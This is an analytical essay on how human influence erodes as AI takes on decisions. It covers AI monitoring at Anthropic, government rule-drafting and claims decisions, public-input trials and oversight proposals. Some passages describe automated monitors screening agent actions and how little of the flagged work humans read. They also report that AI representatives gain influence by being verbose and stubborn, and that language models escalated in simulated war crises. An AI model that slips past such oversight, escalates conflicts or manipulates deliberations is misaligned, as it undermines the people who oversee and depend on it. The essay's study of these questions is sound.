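IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction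 while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even allowing for Claude having done the rating. But the scale measures who does the work. A researcher who chooses the question, reads the result and decides what to try next may have more influence over the company's research than when she wrote all the code herself. The 26% therefore shows large-scale delegation, but not whether staff defer to the results.

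An automated system screens every action an agent is about to take. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Automated systems choose around 50 of those, or about one in 2,000, for staff to read. Fifty may be plenty if the systems choose well. But like the housing officials who saw only the top five estates, the staff can't easily find out what the ranking left at the bottom.

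The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Six weeks of consultation looked long in the planning department for the same reason, because the analysis took only an hour. A company in this position could hire more reviewers, write less code or check less of it. Anthropic's own figures show that fewer interventions needn't mean worse supervision. Between August and December 2025, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic employees, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had evidently become more reliable, which would account for at least some of the drop.

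Outsiders can verify little of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams so that they can monitor such figures. The non-profit evaluator METR has already carried out one assessment with a high level of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That reason may well be genuine, but outsiders who want a say in how fast AI should build AI still have to rely on conclusions without seeing what supports them.

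### Rules and claims in government

Governments have begun to use AI to draft rules and decide claims, two jobs that give officials much of their influence. The evidence for this is mostly journalism and official documents, and includes few measurements.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. The department's top lawyer told staff that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". Under the plan, the department delegates the writing but keeps its formal authority. Officials can change any draft before they publish it. US agencies must then normally invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency can't justify. However, a first draft settles many small questions that nobody thinks to reopen, so officials' influence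 depends on how much of the draft they rewrite.

Governments can also use AI to choose which rules to abolish. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had used an AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, or more than a hundred every working day. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law several times, so at least one person was still checking its work. The speed suggests that staff could not have examined every section closely, but nobody has published how often they overruled the tool.

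In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether it should pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal.

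Whether the clinician's decision is a real check depends largely on how long she has to make it. At three minutes a case, she could examine 160 requests in an eight-hour day. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal that an algorithm had prepared for them to sign. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, one doctor could sign 24,000 refusals in the same eight hours, and her signature would be no evidence that anyone had considered the patient's case.

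Appeals are also a weaker safeguard than they appear because few people use them. The health research organisation KFF (2025) examined decisions by the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, whether or not the insurers had used AI. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of refusals, but more than 80% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't conclude that most refusals were wrong. Still, many patients who had a good chance of changing the insurer's decision probably let it stand by not appealing.

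### A smaller share of the national income

The evidence so far is about explicit choices to approve, reject or appeal. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and economists have no direct measure of that. The nearest familiar statistic is the share of national income that goes to employees.

Pay and benefits for US employees have fallen to roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. We would expect this if companies were replacing workers with machines and the machines' owners were keeping the proceeds.

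We would also expect labour's share of income to fall for other reasons. It had already fallen by several percentage points between 1970 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which economists attribute to causes including foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The statistic leaves out most of what self-employed people earn, so it drops when employees become contractors. It can also fall while total pay rises. If pay grows by 3% in a year and total income by 5%, a 50% share becomes about 49%.

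To attribute the fall in labour's share of income to AI, economists would have to compare industries that adopted it early with similar ones that didn't, and find that the share fell further in the first group. Even that would show relative disempowerment only in income. Workers' leverage depends on what an employer would lose if they stopped working, which can differ a lot from what it pays them. A few technicians who keep a data centre running may earn a tiny share of its income and still be able to shut it down.

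### What nobody has measured

No study appears to have measured how closely a real institution's decisions followed what people wanted before and after AI use became routine there. The RAND metrics of who could make the final decision would help describe the formal arrangements, but they would not capture cases like that of the testers who approved the dangerous command.

A direct way to measure people's influence is to change the recorded requests and check whether the decision changes too. The housing office could do part of this in an afternoon by moving 500 complaints about damp, on paper, from one estate to another and running the ranking again. If the order stayed the same, the complaints were having no effect on it. Testing the officials would be harder, because they would have to decide twice without knowing which set of complaints was real. To find out whether AI had made the office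 less responsive, someone would also need the same measurement from the years when clerks read the comments, and hardly any institution would have thought to make one.

Nobody has measured how reversible these changes are. The colonoscopy study covers six months at four centres, and the ratings from Claude's users cover about a year, whereas people who expect gradual disempowerment mostly expect it to take decades. Researchers could ask an institution to work without its AI systems for a week every year and record what it could no longer do.

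Much of the most detailed evidence also comes from one company's data about its own products, and covers only the people who use them. If a developer uses an AI agent to write software that tenants depend on for repairs, we can tell from the data how often she overruled the agent, but not whether any of the tenants' wishes reached her or the agent.

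## Trials of large-scale public input, direct and through AI representatives

Whoever builds or runs an AI system can simply ask tenants what they want. Companies and universities have tried this with groups of a few hundred to several thousand people. Lately they have also had AI systems speak for participants, or predict what people would say without asking them. Critics doubt that anyone can consult so many people well, and question whether a person has had a say if an AI answered for them.

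### Pol.is and agreement across groups

Pol.is is an online tool for finding out what a large number of people agree on. Participants write short statements, such as "the council should mend lifts before it paints stairwells", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They can't reply to one another, so a few determined arguers can't dominate the discussion. The software groups participants who vote alike, then identifies statements that have broad support in every group.

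The software scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 900 residents fall into one group and 100 into another. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group has 82% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement supported by 70% of each group has less support overall, but scores 0.49. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. It also means that the 100 people affect the score as much as the other 900, so the results depend heavily on how the software divides people into groups.

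The best-known use of Pol.is was in Taiwan, where vTaiwan, a consultation project run by volunteer programmers with government support, used it in 2015 to ask people how to regulate Uber. The government drew on the points of agreement when it changed the rules the following year. By early 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 national issues, and by its own count more than 80% of them had led to government action. However, ministers were free to ignore the results, and "action" could fall far short of what participants wanted.

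Tessler and colleagues point out that voting on separate statements captures little of people's reasoning. Two tenants might agree that the rents are unfair, one because hers is too high and the other because her neighbour's is too low.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic used Pol.is to find out what rules the public would write for a chatbot. The company trains its Claude models partly on a list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and Claude learns to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution.

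Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules and vote on them. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

The organisers had to make many choices to turn these statements into a constitution. They admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because others had sent in off-topic statements during pilots. They removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible, which left 275. They kept those with enough support in both opinion groups found by Pol.is, merged similar ones, and reworded them to suit the training method. Anthropic published these choices and wasn't sure all of them were right. For example, removing duplicates stopped popular ideas from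 counting several times, but it may also have hidden how popular they were.

The constitution did not cover questions on which the two groups disagreed. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good above individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first, so Anthropic left out both statements. The method is good at finding rules that most people accept, but somebody else still has to settle the disputed questions.

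The public's constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well at language and maths, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed somewhat less social bias on all nine dimensions of one test.

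Anthropic acknowledged that the two models may have turned out so similar, despite their very different constitutions, partly because it used the same example prompts to train both. Some of the public's principles may have had no bearing on those prompts. Anthropic also ran only a few tests, and none measured how faithfully each model followed its constitution.

Neither model became a product, but in March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the idea to this research.

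### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the AI mediator mentioned earlier, lets participants explain their views more fully. It uses a ranked voting rule to choose between statements. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from reasoned discussion.

Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements meant to express what the group has in common. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce a new set of drafts, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per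 question.

DeepMind's researchers tested the machine on 5,734 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest preference, but the machine wrote its statements in seconds while the mediators needed several minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion, and a sample that matched the UK population gave similar results.

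Tessler and colleagues report that the predicted election contributed more to this success than any other part of the system. They also found that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minority views more weight than that. Minorities and people who worry about majority rule may welcome this, but participants had not chosen it. An organisation could adjust the voting rule to give a minority more or less weight, so whoever sets the rule has some influence over the outcome.

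No public body had to act on the statements. The experiment shows that a machine can quickly help strangers find wording they mostly agree with, which is easier than getting them to agree on what to do.

### A thousand people and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has run its own public consultations on the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. It began in 2023 by funding outside teams to test ways of gathering public views. OpenAI reported that some teams found the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI and more enthusiastic about how models behaved. The company then set up a team to collect public feedback and build it into its systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*.

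The main result so far comes from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

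The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and it acknowledged that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with people just as often if the Spec had said something slightly different. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants had nowhere to record objections to anything the prompts didn't cover, which is a mild case of the legibility trap.

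Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and AI systems proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the technology vendor OwnYourAI, one change that OpenAI adopted clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

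Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because it could enable manipulation on a very large scale. Many also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The first decision illustrates a weakness of the method, since someone judging one answer at a time has no reason to consider what would happen if a million people received similar ones. OpenAI admits this, and also that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

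### Three ways to divide a budget

In every trial so far, people had to contribute each time the organisers wanted their views. Tools that summarise or mediate a discussion make each hour of participation more productive, but nobody has time to discuss every policy that affects them. An AI representative could take part in those discussions on their behalf.

The largest test of this idea is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), by Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They call AI representatives "pluralistic agents". They recruited Americans through an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 who finished, 68 failed an attention check, which left 746.

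Each participant helped to divide an imaginary budget between four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the money could go towards requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, or paying people for their data. Everyone took part in three processes, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an invented person.
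- With an AI representative, the participant answered three questions in a short interview. The representative then debated with four other agents on the participant's behalf.
- With a single AI, the participant answered the same kind of questions, and the AI wrote the budget alone. It also drew on four mock interviews with invented people.

In the first two processes, a separate AI drafted a budget and revised it as the discussion went on.

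Participants generally preferred to speak for themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They mostly thought their representative had described their views accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. Even so, one complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt their representative "was steamrolled". Others who took part directly found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

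### What 68% and 82% mean

Anthis and colleagues report that AI representatives recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. The gap is the difference between people's ratings of direct discussion and of the single AI. For example, if satisfaction were 50 out of 100 with the single AI and 60 with direct discussion, a representative that scored 56.8 would have recovered 68% of the gap.

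The percentages therefore don't mean that 68% of people were satisfied, or that a representative gave people 68% of the influence they would otherwise have had. They also depend on which measure is used. The table gives the scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Measure | Direct discussion's lead over the single AI | Representative's lead over the single AI | Share of gap recovered |
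|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | about 40% |

Anthis and colleagues highlight the two most favourable results. But when participants compared the processes side by side, which is closest to the choice they would face in practice, representatives recovered only a little over half of the gap. The gaps are also fairly small, so a representative could recover most of one without pleasing people very much.

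The 82% figure for fairness is uncertain. The difference between direct discussion and representatives was not statistically significant, so people may have thought them equally fair. But the data are also compatible with a difference of up to 0.12, or 40% of the gap.

The biggest limitation is that every other discussant was an AI, so the study didn't compare representatives with an ordinary meeting, in which people might enjoy one another's company or get shouted down. Participants who imagined a discussion with other humans were evenly split on whether they would prefer it to a representative. Each budget also included only one real person's views, and nobody was going to spend money based on it.

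It isn't clear why people preferred to take part themselves. The preference remained almost as strong when Anthis and colleagues allowed for how accurately people thought their representative had spoken for them. People may value taking part for its own sake, or they may want to respond to what others say. People's preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average during direct discussion and by 13.9 when a representative spoke for them. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it illustrates a problem with representation. A tenant who hears that another block has no heating might decide that her lift can wait, but her AI representative can draw only on what she said in the interview.

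### Wordy and stubborn representatives

Anthis and colleagues measured influence separately from satisfaction, because satisfaction ratings can't show whether a representative gives anyone influence. They used thousands of discussions between AI agents representing 368 invented people.

They compared the budget each invented person wanted with the one the group settled on. To calculate the similarity, they added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group split it equally, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity would be 80.

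In 6,000 discussions between agents running on Google's Gemini models, the final budget's similarity to what a represented person wanted averaged 75.0 points. When the same person had no representative in the group, the average was 68.8. Having one representative among five therefore added 6.2 points, and the rest of the similarity did not depend on the person being represented.

The instructions people gave their representatives also mattered. The table shows the gains in the Gemini experiment. The figures in the first two rows are based on the assumption that the effect is the same at every step along the scale.

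| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writing messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Being as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | 3.1 points |
| Stating the exact percentages the person wants | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last of five in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least influential | 1.3 points |

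If the gains add up, a long-winded, stubborn representative has an advantage of about 6.5 points over a brief, obliging one, slightly more than the average benefit of being represented at all. Exaggerating worked no better than stating what the person actually wanted. Whether an agent relied on logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

The same instructions helped in a further 5,947 discussions, with agents running on models from five companies. The choice of model mattered there too. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than the rest, and those running on a Mistral model had less. If people brought their own representatives to a real decision, those who could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted.

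Confident, talkative people also dominate human meetings, but anyone can tell an AI to be verbose and stubborn, and people have a reason to do so. Participants in the human experiment whose representatives happened to be less cooperative were keener on being represented. If everyone gave the same instruction, the advantage would disappear, but discussions would be much longer and produce fewer compromises. Anthis and colleagues suggest that organisers could prevent some of this by limiting how often or how much each agent speaks, but nobody has yet tested how well that works. In the study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

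These experiments support the view that being represented by an AI can count as having a say, because the outcome depended on what the represented parties wanted. But those parties were AI systems, and AI agents may understand one another more easily than they understand a tenant who has never had to divide a budget. A better test would vary what real people tell their AI representatives and check whether the decision changes.

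Anthis and colleagues also hope that representatives could join discussions that most people can't, because the subject is too technical or the information is confidential. For example, a company might let a thousand representatives read a secret safety report. But the people represented would have to trust the result, as they would with independent reviewers, and couldn't tell whether their representative had argued well or given in too easily.

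### Publics that nobody asks

An organisation can skip even the interview and have a model predict what people would say. Researchers call the result a simulated public. It costs very little and can answer thousands of questions overnight, so it appeals to anyone who thinks consultation is too slow.

An AI representative's accuracy depends on what the model already knows about the person it represents. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had an AI agent predict each person's answers to a long-running social survey. The agents were right about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

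Results from 2025 were less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The twins' answers also varied less. The twins were more accurate for better-educated, richer or politically moderate people, so a simulated public could reproduce the bias towards well-off participants that makes ordinary consultations unfair.

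OpenAI tested a narrower kind of prediction using data from its Model Spec study. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored new answers using the criteria that participants had written for a good answer to each prompt. They asked 982 people, most of whom had been in the original study, to rank the new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

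Predictions of this kind are more accurate for groups than for individuals, because averaging partly cancels out people's quirks. Averaging doesn't remove the model's own errors, however. If the model overestimates support for a rent increase by eight points, simulating a million residents will still give an answer eight points too high, and nobody will notice unless someone asks real residents.

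Simulated people may also be too easy to please. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write rules for governing large groups of AI agents, on behalf of the same 368 invented people. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but also in another group's policy 69% of the time. More than 90% of the policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers switched to budgets because they needed a task on which the agents would keep disagreeing. They don't claim that their invented people accurately predict human behaviour, and an organisation that treated simulated people as a real public might conclude that almost everyone supported its plans.

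AI systems can combine predictions with real testimony. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview people aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Another model used the interviews to estimate how much each person would support proposals such as a higher minimum wage. People could see the results on a chart, where they could also listen to clips of others describing their experiences, and could correct the model if they thought it had misjudged them.

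In a randomised experiment, 181 people saw decisions that went against what they had said they wanted. Those who used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. This is useful because democracies need losers who accept the result. But the experiment also shows that people can come to see a process as more legitimate without gaining influence over the decision. A city could use a similar display to make residents feel better about a choice it had already made.

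A simulated public could, in principle, give people some influence if the model's predictions changed whenever people changed their minds and the city acted on those predictions. But the predictions can't reflect a change of mind that has left no trace in the model's data, and residents who don't know about the simulation can't correct it. The housing office could simulate 6,000 tenants every spring without learning that a lift had started to fail on frosty mornings.

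### Advice that nobody has to take

Almost all of these exercises were experimental or advisory. Critics object that an organisation can consult people well, publish their views and then do something else, because nobody outside it can make it follow the advice.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that a range of internal staff approve the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes, but that feedback competes with internal findings, new policies and new products. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, it repeated that it writes the document and sets the boundaries.

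The law professor Gilad Abiri makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks Anthropic staff and outside reviewers. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the constitution doesn't mention the experiment with a thousand Americans. Abiri argues that the experiment showed the public could help write a constitution and that the result would be different, so Anthropic can't claim it had no alternative. Abiri praises the company for explaining its principles so openly, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

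Abiri is right that openness is different from accountability, but goes too far in saying that Anthropic ignored the evidence, since the company had adopted the disability rights principle two years earlier. The experiment also provides only weak support for the claim that public input would make a big difference, because the two models behaved so similarly. The more basic criticism still holds, because Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt. Even a constitution written entirely by the public might not have applied to every model, since Anthropic has said that it might train models for the US military on different principles.

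Advice can still have influence. Taiwan's government wasn't obliged to follow the Uber consultation, but it used the results. An advisory process is also safer to experiment with, and few people would want the first version of a new method to be binding on a company. OpenAI had a good reason for rejecting tailored political content, and a binding vote by the same thousand people might have led to a worse policy.

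The fate of the erotica proposal gives a better idea of who had influence. Many of the people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 were in favour, and that October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would get an adult mode. Five months later the company shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objectors may well have been right, but OpenAI needs its staff to keep working and its investors to keep investing, whereas it needed nothing more from the people it had surveyed.

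## Proposals for keeping people in the decision

OpenAI could put aside what many of its survey participants wanted because nothing obliged it to follow their answers. Some proposals would create such an obligation. Others would measure who really decides, limit what AI systems may do, spread control among more organisations, or preserve people's ability to take back decisions.

All of these proposals face the same pressures that reduce people's influence. A company that adopts a safeguard may lose business to one that doesn't, or may be tempted to follow the rule on paper while changing very little. Somebody also has to pay for the safeguard, usually before anyone can tell whether it was necessary.

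### Measuring who decides

An institution can lose touch with what people want without its records showing it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose several indicators. Statisticians could report AI's share of national output separately from the shares that go to workers and to owners of capital. They could also track how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The complexity of new laws could roughly indicate whether people can still follow them.

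Some of these figures would be hard to produce. If an architect lets AI do most of the drawings and then signs the design, someone has to decide how much of her fee counts as AI's output. Kulveit and colleagues list two harder open questions: how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical.

Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at RAND, focus on particular decisions. Developers already test whether a new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and RAND's planned agency audits would add a test of how the model affects human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track who could settle a decision over several years, because no single change looks catastrophic. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat this as a measure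 of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

A yearly audit of the hypothetical housing office would have shown that officials chose from twelve estates in the first year and five in the second, and that in the third they had no choice unless they objected in time. The audit would have taken a few hours and delayed no one's work, so competition gives organisations little reason to drop this kind of measurement.

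Evasion is a bigger problem, especially once officials are held to a figure. If the council required them to override one recommendation in ten, they could comply by swapping two estates near the bottom of the list and leaving the top three alone. Auditors would be harder to fool if they didn't announce in advance what they would check.

### Requiring a human decision

European law already requires people to take part in some decisions. Under the EU's data protection law, people generally have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation could try to get round this by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on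 it when deciding whether to lend. In effect, the judges considered what determined the decision in practice as well as who formally made it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two checkers can still miss most errors. The people who tested Claude Code refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so two such people working independently would together catch about 25%.

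At the housing office, a law requiring officials to choose the three estates would have little effect if they could copy the system's top three. The law could also require them to read a random sample of 300 comments, which would take about two hours, but the sample would have only a 1 in 20 chance of including the comment about the lift that fails on frosty mornings. An official could read all 6,000 comments once a year, but an insurer that decides thousands of claims a day could not do anything similar.

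Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people give up by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit. If only some countries accept such limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. They conclude that limits on AI will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps", although these could allow time to develop something better. That judgement is convincing for companies and armies with fast-moving rivals, but less so for a housing office, which has no rivals and could keep its limits for as long as the council wanted.

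### When the human makes the decision worse

Some people object that keeping humans in a decision can make it worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, which will be true of more decisions as AI improves.

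Suppose an AI system handles 100 repair requests and gets 90 right. An official who reviews them all corrects four of the ten mistakes but overrules nine of the 90 correct decisions. The office now gets 85 right and has also paid for her time.

The law scholar Ben Green makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them, so requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look safe. It can also shift the blame to whoever signed the decision.

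One reply is that people should check the decisions where they are most likely to help. If the official reviews only the 20 requests the system is least certain about, and these include eight of the ten mistakes, the same rates of success and error would raise the total to about 92 correct decisions. People also do better when they know something the system doesn't, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County apparently did. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people alone were better than the AI.

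The other reply is that counting correct decisions assumes everyone agrees on what is correct. A system may predict better than any official which roof will leak first, but residents can still reasonably disagree with how it ranks roofs against lifts. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get democratic approval. These replies are good reasons to give people authority over aims and doubtful cases, but not to make an official sign every decision.

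### Minimum participation, and a promise about war

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, such as democratic government, critical infrastructure and the military. For example, when the invented housing board had five humans and two AI systems, two humans and both AIs could pass a proposal. Requiring at least three human votes as well would prevent this. But the AIs could still block a proposal that only three humans supported. The minimum would also have little effect if three of the humans approved whatever the AIs recommended.

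Human involvement seems especially valuable in war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulated crises in which five older language models all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

The United States and China have reportedly agreed on a limit of this kind. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave two versions of it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone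 choosing a single target, but the second might not.

Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in control of military AI appeared in no written statement from their talks. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, reported that neither side had spelled out how it would enforce the commitment. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, still had no explanation from either government of how it would work. A narrower but clearer understanding came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, which Renshaw and Hunnicutt quoted in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

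Even a detailed treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and the two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector who saw an officer at every launch screen couldn't easily tell whether each officer had ten minutes to decide or only ten seconds, and each side would gain speed by secretly shortening that time. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control, but they describe a more modest alternative in which countries build confidence by being more open about their military AI.

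### Keeping property in human hands

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting AI systems' ability to own assets and participate in markets. If AI systems can't own anything, they can't accumulate wealth that they might use to outbid people for land or energy. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, which makes direct ownership harder.

An AI system can control property without owning it, though. A human owner can let it run a company, approving everything it does. In the 2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American company law might even allow software to run a company with no human members. A ban on AI systems owning property would have changed nothing at the housing office, because the city owned the estates throughout.

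Another suggestion is to tax AI revenue and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important work. In the earlier example, a person cost $5,000 a month and an equally productive AI worker cost $1,000. A firm would have a financial reason to prefer the AI unless the subsidy was at least $4,000 a month. If the AI's price fell to $100, the subsidy would have to cover 98% of the person's pay. She would keep her income and her place in the firm, and might notice things that the AI missed. But a strike would cost the firm almost nothing, so the subsidy would not restore the influence that comes from being needed.

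### From advice to binding power

Limits on AI don't by themselves give the public any influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes. The trials described earlier made consultation faster, but almost all were advisory.

Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels, a scale that grades how much power over a decision an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. They took inspiration from the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. The table applies their six levels to the housing office.

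| Level | What the democratic process does | How it might work at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Officials and their AI system choose the estates |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Residents comment, and the office interprets the comments as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies unless those in charge amend or veto it by a set procedure | A residents' panel writes the ranking rule, and the director can veto it only on grounds published in advance |
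| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rule applies unless an agreed procedure finds it illegal or impossible to carry out |
| 4 | Starts automatically under a set condition | A new panel meets whenever the office changes its AI system or receives fewer than 1,000 comments |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Residents' bodies decide when panels meet and how they work, with checks on one another |

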